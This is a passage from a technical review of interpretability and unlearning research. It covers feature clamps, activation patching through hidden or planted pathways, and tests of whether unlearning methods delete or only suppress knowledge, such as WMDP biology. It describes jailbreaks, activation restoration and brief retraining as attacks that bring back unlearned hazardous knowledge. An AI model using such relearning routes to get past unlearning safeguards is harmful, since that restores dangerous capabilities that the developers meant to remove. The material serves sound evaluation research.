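The run-time result shows that the model does not need these four features to write insecure code. The result from amplifying them is weaker evidence, because a rate of 88% has little room to rise. We would expect both results if the features merely accompany this behavior, but also if they are a few of many parts of the model that can each sustain it.

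Enkhbayar favours the second explanation, arguing that redundant circuits make up for the missing features at run time and that only a change to the weights can remove the habit. The training result doesn't establish this. Holding four features at zero during training does nothing by itself to the other circuits, and could even teach the model to rely on them more. The updates to the weights must have removed the habit, and fine-tuning might have produced similar updates without holding the features at zero. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on secure code alone brought the rate down to 10%, below the model's starting rate.

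Repeating the fine-tuning twice, once with no features held and once with four equally active random features held, would distinguish between these possibilities. If all three versions reached 0%, the features would be irrelevant. If only the original did, holding those features would have changed what the model learned, even though zeroing them afterwards had no effect. This is possible because a feature can affect which weights change during training without being necessary once training ends.

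The 0% may also reflect a small sample. The rates in the Llama experiments are all multiples of one in thirty, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If the final test used a similar number, a true rate of nearly 10% could still produce no insecure code in the sample.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* shows how long such an effect might last. It fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP biology questions themselves while the guardrails held the chosen features at −500 on flagged inputs. Accuracy dropped to about the guessing rate and stayed there for roughly six passes through the questions, then began to climb as the model learned the answers without using those features normally. A habit that scores zero straight after training could therefore still return after more training. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that tests of a model's output can't distinguish deleted features from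 suppressed ones.

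## Planted pathways: testing interventions that create unnatural activations

A replacement value can violate positivity without misleading researchers, as long as later layers respond to it much as they would to a natural value. But it may also activate pathways that natural inputs never use. The model's answer may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

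### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resampled values come from real inputs, so they might seem safe. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a simple example to show that they can still put a model into an unnatural state. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the point (0, 0). The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on the edge of the disc. If a researcher takes one number from each, the result is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

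$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Each number occurs naturally, but the pair lies 41% farther out than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape without this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each number doesn't depend on the others. Real activations tend to vary together, so resampling one neuron without changing the others will sometimes create a combination that no input produces.

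Grant and colleagues also measured three common interventions in Llama-based models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find one or more directions along which swapping values between two inputs also swaps the model's behaviour. For each method, they calculated the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another. All three methods produced activations farther from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. A clamp that only shifts the original activation along one feature's direction avoids the reconstruction problem.

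### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a weight matrix $W$ maps a vector $v$ to zero, then adding $v$ to an activation $h$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$, however unnatural $h+v$ is. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output.

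Their example is a small network that adds up the outputs of three units and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and class-B inputs activate none. Unit 3 computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero on every natural input. Mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class-B activation:

| Class-B activation | After the patch | Active unit | Sum |
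|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |

Both patches succeed, and 0.25 and 0.5 are the same sums that natural class-A inputs give, so you can't tell from the output that the patch in the bottom row worked through a unit the network never uses. That patch works only because it pushes $h_4$ below 0, its lowest natural value. At 0, all three units would have been inactive and the answer would still have been "B". A feature that has no effect when set to zero but flips the answer at −20 could be acting through an unused unit in the same way.

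An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patch in the bottom row still gives "A" while a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the answer switches to a third class. On natural inputs, a signal below 1 never causes that switch. Finding every such effect would require testing every context. Farrell and colleagues' 97 questions on other subjects are useful evidence that their clamp does little damage, but they can't rule out damage of this kind.

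Whether a divergence is pernicious depends on the claim: a hidden pathway undermines a contribution claim but not an output claim.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already built an intervention that produces the right answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is zero for every input.

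| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural, $x = 5$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $x = 1$, with $h_3$ taken from $x = 5$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $x = 1$, patched along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The diagonal patch works because its direction combines $h_1$, the only one of the two that differs between the inputs, with $h_2$, the only one that can change the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries information about the input through the network.

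Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, they used DAS to look for one that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the hidden neurons of the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell when they swapped values between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

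| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that does not affect the MLP block's output or, in the residual stream, the name-mover heads. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on this part. Swapping the block's whole activation even made the model favor the right name slightly more. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

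They obtained similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole block. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a standard fact-editing method that makes a small change to one weight matrix. This could explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. If editing a layer changes what a model recalls, that is therefore weak evidence that the layer held the fact.

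Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and object to the test. Even $h_3$, the number that really carries the input in the small network, has a disconnected part by this definition. Without that part, patching from 5 to 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct explanation would fail the test too. They also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. For the facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, so it might not work for any other pair.

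Wu and colleagues seem right that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test by itself. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the directions. The −8% is harder to explain if the MLP block normally passes on the order of the names, because swapping its whole activation should then have passed on the other order. Two signals in the block could cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this happens in every block where such a direction exists. They also defend the 46.7% as a large effect for one component, since three like it would be enough to change the answer.

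### Pathways with an off switch

Neither side could settle how often this happens, because nobody knows for certain which mechanism an intervention used in a trained model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, layer, pathway type and random seed.

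Each planted unit responds to one direction $u$ in the input $x$ of a later layer:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

The threshold $b$ is set slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If that highest value is 3 and the threshold is 3.2, the unit has zero activation on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that raises $u \cdot x$ to 4.2 gives it an activation of 1. When active, many of the units make the model more likely to give the answer a researcher hopes for.

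Some pathways are visible in single neurons, because they either consist of new neurons that are normally at zero or push one or 64 existing neurons outside their usual range. Others spread the push over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

In the benchmark's two tasks, the model chose a pronoun after text such as "The king from Paris said that" and chose "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". Switching off the planted pathways provides the ground truth about whether an intervention relied on them. Suppose an intervention changes "he" to "she" as intended. If the answer goes back to "he" with the pathways off, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

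### Distance from natural activations

One way to catch wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). They evaluated each by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

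On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than chance, because successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, and weaker ones might give a different ranking. The distances did better than chance when the comparison included failed interventions, but researchers usually draw conclusions from the successes.

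Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used a check of this kind in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where they edited activations in Gemma 3 27B to find where the model stores its confidence in an answer. At the most important token, the cosine similarity between natural activations mostly ranged from 0.998 to 1. Mean ablation gave 0.999, within that range. Their stronger steering gave 0.992 and 0.994, slightly below it, although the paper describes all the shifts as within natural variability. Their control is more persuasive than these figures because edits of a similar size at the next token had no effect on stated confidence, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. Neither check would detect a hidden pathway that responds only at the important token.

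Making edits more natural may not solve the problem either. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls edited activations towards natural ones. Small penalties reduced the distance between the two without reducing accuracy, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

### Restricting the later layers to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the edit. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range it covers at the last token on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then rerun the edited model, force every neuron back into its range layer by layer, and measure how much of the margin disappears:

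$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{margin after the edit} - \text{margin with neurons restricted}\big)}{\text{typical natural margin}}$$

The margin is the new answer's lead over the old one. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. Suppose an edit gives "she" a lead of 5, the typical lead is 4, and the restriction changes the lead to −1. The lead has dropped by 6, so the HPC is 6/4 = 1.5, and the edit relied on unnatural activity to change the answer. A harmless divergence has an HPC of 0 because it doesn't change the later neurons.

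Here are the ranges of AUROC over all four models and both tasks:

| Test | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways hidden in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting each neuron to its range (HPC) | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also moving each layer towards similar natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways are unsurprising, because forcing a planted neuron back to zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They therefore call these cases sanity checks. The hidden combinations are a more realistic challenge, and HPC mostly struggled with them. It scored 0.94 in GPT-2 on "is" or "are", but it scored no more than 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving each layer towards similar natural activations helped in most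 cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen no test was reliably better than chance.

### Interventions found by searching

Methods that search for an effective edit are especially likely to find a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their margin from those pathways. They then stopped DAS from using the main directions in which natural activations vary or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways.

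In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of ordinary DAS successes depended on planted pathways. A training penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a natural route was already available. The penalty did not have the same effect on restricted DAS, whose remaining successes on visible pathways still came almost entirely from planted ones.

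Farrell and colleagues also ran a search, though a less direct one, when they selected features by their effect at −20. If pushing some directions in Gemma below zero activates hidden pathways, this selection could have favoured those directions.

### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the four models without any planted pathways, counting a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. They added the indirect-object task for three of the models.

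For ordinary interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task. Replacing the whole activation with its value from a matched prompt never produced a suspicious success. This is reassuring for matched resample ablation, despite the example of the disc.

Restricted DAS also looked natural in most cases. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and none of the successes was suspicious. The real signal probably extends beyond a few main directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

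Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the choice between "is" and "are", 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes were suspicious with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On pronouns, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were suspicious. All the suspicious successes came from edits at the last token, which pushed normally active neurons outside their range instead of activating inactive ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no off switch to confirm the mechanism, and restricting the neurons may itself disturb later layers.

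In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when they were hidden in combinations of neurons. The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that visible pathways are rare on these simple grammatical tasks, but almost no evidence about hidden ones. HPC also examines only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other tokens.

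### What a test of a negative clamp would need

Liu and Chen didn't test negative clamps or any other edit to SAE features. Their closest intervention was mean-difference patching, which they scaled up to five times the natural difference. In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of its successes were suspicious. If a feature is at 10 on biology text and 0 elsewhere, clamping it from 10 to −20 moves it by three times the natural difference, which is within the range they tested. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about −20, except on tokens where the feature is weak. It doesn't apply to a clamp at −500, which is far outside that range.

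There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a negative clamp keeps later layers within their natural range. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is related, but it asks whether a feature's ordinary statistics can predict how stable steering will be and how far its side effects will spread. A direct test on question 841, about the bats, would need at least the following:

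- Measurements at the right tokens. The clamp acts mainly on the words of option A, and only attention heads can carry its effect from there to the last token. The test would have to restrict the outputs of heads as well as neurons, and do so at the clamped tokens too.
- A suitable set of natural runs. HPC uses runs that give the same answer, which here is option C. If the claim is that the model lost its knowledge, the best comparison is with questions on which the unedited model wrongly chooses C, not those on which C is correct.
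- The lead of A over C, with and without the restriction, at several values from 0 to −20. This would show whether unnatural activity begins at about the same value as the change of answer.
- A planted pathway in the same Gemma model, to find out what the test can detect.

If restricting the later layers brought A back, the clamp would have relied on unnatural activity, and the flip to C would be poor evidence about what the feature normally does. If the model still chose C, the clamp could have worked without unnatural activity in those layers. Templeton and colleagues suspect that steering needs values outside the observed range because it changes one feature at a time, while related features are normally active together. If so, a large change to one feature compensates for not changing the related ones, and later layers might stay within their usual range. But the model could also still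 choose C because of a pathway hidden in a combination of neurons, so the planted pathways in Gemma would have to include that kind as well.

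## Restoring a suppressed capability: tests of whether it was deleted

An ablation removes something from a working model. To test whether a model still has a capability it no longer shows, researchers instead try to restore that capability. They may reword the questions, write old activations into the model, or train it a little more.

If the capability returns while the edit is still in place and the weights are unchanged, the edit did not block every route to the answer. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, restored 90 of 91 answers that a feature clamp had flipped, even though the clamped features stayed suppressed. If the capability returns only after a little further training, that is evidence against erasure, since the weights must have held most of what was needed. Both conclusions hold only if the researcher didn't supply the missing knowledge during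 the test.

If attempts to restore a capability fail, the strength of the evidence for deletion depends on which methods were tried. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a Yi-6B model whose score on the forgotten material had fallen from 78.9 to 0. Adversarial prompts and jailbreaks raised it to only 0.03, and storing the weights at lower precision didn't help either. Further training then brought the score back to 78.2. Unless that training retaught the facts, they had been in the weights all along, and a researcher who tried only the first three methods would have wrongly concluded that they had been deleted.

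### Putting bird features back into an image classifier

In February 2026, *Suppression or Deletion* applied a recovery test to 12 unlearning methods. The model was an image classifier, pretrained on a large photo collection and then fine-tuned to sort pictures into ten classes. The class to forget was birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another.

The test used an SAE on a middle layer to find the 20 features that best identified birds (40 for gas pumps). Ablating these features in the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes.

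The next step was to run each picture through both the original network and the unlearned one, and change each selected feature in the unlearned network to

$$f' = f_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(f_{\text{orig}} - f_{\text{unl}}), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

The unlearned network's later layers then produced an answer. The paper counted the forgotten class as suppressed if accuracy on it rose, and as deleted if accuracy stayed low. The table gives the highest restored accuracy, in percent, among the three layers tested.

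| Type of method | Names | Birds | Gas pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the pretrained network without the class | Retrain | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Changing the loss or the outputs | AdvNegGrad, RandomLabel, SCRUB | 100, 100, 100 | 82.0, 99.8, 95.9 |
| Adjusting the weights | Finetune, SalUn, UNSIR | 94.0, 96.3, 86.7 | 84.7, 100, 82.3 |
| Making the weights sparse | L1-Sparse | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Weakening weights | SSD, Bad-T, CF-K | 48.3, 0.6, 27.2 | 38.6, 7.4, 0.2 |
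| Resetting layers | EU-K | 0 | 0 |

Most of these networks had scored 0% on the forgotten class before the restoration. Finetune, an exception, still scored 46.9% on birds, so it had never properly forgotten them. The paper concludes that most methods only suppress a class, and that resetting layers deletes it.

### What the restored values bring with them

The restored value is itself a reference value. It comes from running the same picture through a network that can recognise birds, so it already carries the information that the picture shows a bird. The unlearned network may only need to pass that information on.

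The formula makes the problem worse. Suppose a feature is at 3 in the original network:

| Feature in the unlearned network | Value after restoration | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (intact) | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 (weakened) | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0 (gone) | 30 | 30 |

The paper defines suppression as a class's features surviving in the middle layers while something masks them at the output. But if the features survived intact, the edit would do nothing and accuracy would stay at 0%. The edit changes a feature most when the network has lost it completely, raising it to ten times its original value. High restored accuracy shows that the later layers can turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but it is weak evidence that the unlearned network still produces such a signal from a picture.

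The 0% for EU-K is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the reset layers all come after the restored one and the earlier layers are unchanged, both networks have the same features at the restored layer, so there is nothing to restore. The network could then score 0% with all its bird features intact. For Bad-T, restoration lowered accuracy on birds from 9.5% to 0.6% or less. This may be because the edited activations had to pass through the SAE, which loses some information.

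The Retrain result is the most puzzling. The paper attributes it to bird features left over from pretraining, which is plausible for a network pretrained on a large photo collection. However, the retraining never rewarded the network for answering "bird", so it isn't clear why restoring those features would produce that answer 99.6% of the time. Perhaps the tenfold push makes the picture look unlike any of the nine classes the network was trained on, and the network answers "bird" by default, which would be spoofing.

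*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a transplanted activation can supply knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama model on all the fictional authors in TOFU and a second on only some of them. The second model predicted 61% of the words in answers about the authors left out of its training, presumably because many of those words are easy to guess. When the researchers replaced its activation at the last token with the first model's, it predicted 100%. The bird test would count these facts as suppressed in the second model, even though that model was never trained on them.

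A few controls would help to show whether restoration reveals knowledge or inserts it:

- Write one bird's feature values into every picture, including trucks and ships. If the network answers "bird" only for birds, it must be getting something from the picture. If it answers "bird" for everything, the inserted values determine the answer.
- Pretrain a network without any birds, make two copies, and teach birds to only one. Then restore the other copy with the first one's values. Any success must come from the inserted values, because there is nothing to reveal.
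- Vary the multiplier from 0 to 1 before going higher. If accuracy rises only well beyond 1, the network is responding to values the original never had on that picture.
- Push random features equally far, and also pass activations through the SAE without changing them. These runs would show how much of the result comes from general disruption.

Another solution is to reverse the transplant. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, write the unlearned model's activations into the original model, which knows the facts. If the original model can still produce a fact, the transplanted activations probably preserve it. To find out how large the damage should be if the fact is missing, they repeat the transplant with activations from a model that never saw the fact. For each layer,

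$$\text{share erased} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{damage from the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{damage from the never-taught model's activations}}\right)$$

with damage measured as the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. If the never-taught activations lower it by 2 and the unlearned ones by 0.5, the share is 25%. The overall score is an average over layers, weighted by the damage in the denominator. In a small Llama model, the scores behaved sensibly. Models that had missed 10%, 50% and 100% of the facts during training scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

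A low score is good evidence that knowledge remains. A high score is less conclusive, because unnatural activations can also damage the original model's predictions. If RMU fills the residual stream with meaningless activations, the original model may fail even though the stream still contains the fact. Because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't show any damage beyond what a missing fact would cause.

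### A small network with every contribution in view

In September 2026, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a network small enough to measure separately what it reports, what it can recover and what it still represents. It squeezes 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Each input is a feature with a known meaning, present 10% of the time. The target is one of these features, B. The length of B's column in the encoder matrix $E$ gives the size of its contribution to the hidden state $h$. To suppress B, the researchers trained the network with a penalty on its output.

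They first kept the encoder fixed, so B's contribution couldn't change. Afterwards, B's output was almost always zero and could no longer distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it (AUROC 0.505, where 0.5 is chance). They then restored a single number, B's old bias, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. Recovery was partial, since the network detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

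The objection to the bird experiment doesn't apply to this test, because a bias is the same for every input and so can't carry information about whether B is present in a particular one. The recovered ability to detect B must come from what the network still computes.

Samanta and colleagues also built a restoration that failed. They replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which turned B's negative scores into positive outputs. B's output rose when B was present, as it would in a real recovery, but it rose more when B was absent. The AUROC was 0.159, much worse than chance. Testing only inputs that contained B could have made this look like a success. The published accuracies for restored birds cover only pictures of birds, so they can't rule out the same mistake.

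The results changed when the encoder could also learn. The table compares the two cases for 30 networks in which B shared an axis with another feature. The last three columns are AUROCs. A probe is a separate predictor trained to read B from the hidden state. The flexible probe used decision trees.

| Trained during suppression | Size of B's contribution | Output with bias restored | Linear probe | Flexible probe |
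|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.2000 | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Encoder as well | 0.0023 | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.722 |

In the second case, the flexible probe still detected B well above chance, although the bias restoration failed and the linear probe found almost nothing. Those two results together therefore did not prove deletion. The remaining trace was faint. After the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original scale, even the flexible probe fell to 0.502.

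The network can also detect B well when its output is small. With a smoother function (GELU) in place of the ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC barely moved, from 0.853 to 0.851. The network still ranked inputs with B above those without it about as well as before.

The penalty on B wasn't needed to shrink its contribution. Starting from the networks with a fixed encoder, Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B set to zero in the training inputs, it stayed at exactly 0.2. Their explanation is that B is independent of the other features, so for the other outputs it is just noise. If $v$ is B's contribution and the rest of the network is held fixed, the loss on the $n$ features is

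$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^{\top} H v$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to B. Any part of $v$ that disturbs them raises the loss, so training reduces it.

If something similar happened in language models, training on the retain set could cause some of the erasure. But knowledge of virology is hardly independent of the rest of biology, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to language models.

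### Relearning facts that nobody taught again

Retraining is the usual recovery test for language models, but training on forgotten facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others.

They also gave a strict definition of erasure. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is erased if the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

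$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

In other words, the unlearned weights would show no predictable difference if the true answer had been 1949.

Nobody can directly compute whether a model still holds a fact, so Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They trained a model to unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628, and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model had lost the facts, retraining should not improve its accuracy on those 157. As a check, they ran the same retraining on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

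For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This was true of RMU and two other methods, at settings that only slightly reduced performance on other tasks. The ratio isn't corrected for guessing, so if the original model scores 70%, a model that only guesses would have a ratio of 36%. But 88% is far too high to come from guessing, and is strong evidence against the claim that the knowledge was erased.

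Birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, so guessing could account for most of what remained. Results on TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger caution that retraining on some facts might fail to uncover others that are still in the model if each fact is hidden in a different place. They tested a version of this by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then training only the second half to hide them, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%, which shows that the test can detect at least one kind of well-hidden knowledge.

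Later work has found two problems with these tests. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that some tests introduce so much new information that they re-teach the model, and they recommended keeping that information to a minimum. Retraining can also repair general damage to the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearning method had damaged a Zephyr model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forgotten topic by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%. Much of the apparent recovery was probably the model regaining its ability to answer questions at all.

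Other tests measure how fast a capability returns, which requires a baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses models retrained without the forgotten data. When shown five forgotten examples again, models from two unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy sooner than the retrained models did. This comparison is better evidence of leftover information than speed alone, because the retrained models show how quickly a model can learn the material from the examples alone.

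Some unlearning methods resist retraining. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining a model on two of five forgotten topics recovered only 9 of 60 answers on the other three, even after 1,000 steps. But another retraining run in the same paper brought a score back to 58%, so the resistance depended on how the model was retrained.

### Slower recovery from the same starting point

Das and Roy make the more modest claim that their method, which weakens selected directions in a model's weights, increases resistance to recovery. They say explicitly that it isn't irreversible deletion. They compared it with three other methods, starting from models that all scored roughly 40% on WMDP. Pushing activations towards the forgotten topic restored some accuracy in every model, and so did brief retraining. Under the stronger attacks, accuracy recovered more slowly with their method than with the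 others.

Matching the starting scores matters because a model that begins lower has more to regain. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also compares methods at nearly equal forget accuracy.

In a separate test, Das and Roy trained a small set of added weights on 100 biology questions. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology, in percent. The original model scored 64.8%.

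| Unlearning method | Before | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Representation-based | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Das and Roy's | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 16.5 points after 25 steps and 6.1 points after 100. By then, the model treated with gradient ascent had regained 99% of its lost accuracy, and the model treated with Das and Roy's method had regained 76%. An attacker who can run a few hundred steps might not notice much difference.

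Das and Roy also trained linear probes to read the right answer from the model's activations. In the layers they had edited, the probes' accuracy fell to about 31.5%, close to guessing, while the other methods left it at 67–68%. The retraining result makes it unlikely that the knowledge was nearly gone, although the probe result alone would suggest that it was. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible one finds, as happened in the small network.

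The test didn't include a control model that had never learned the biology. Such a model would also improve a little after 100 questions, if only by picking up habits like choosing the longest option. These habits could explain a good part of the early gains in the last row, from 37.8% to 44.5%, but they couldn't easily explain a rise to 58.4%.
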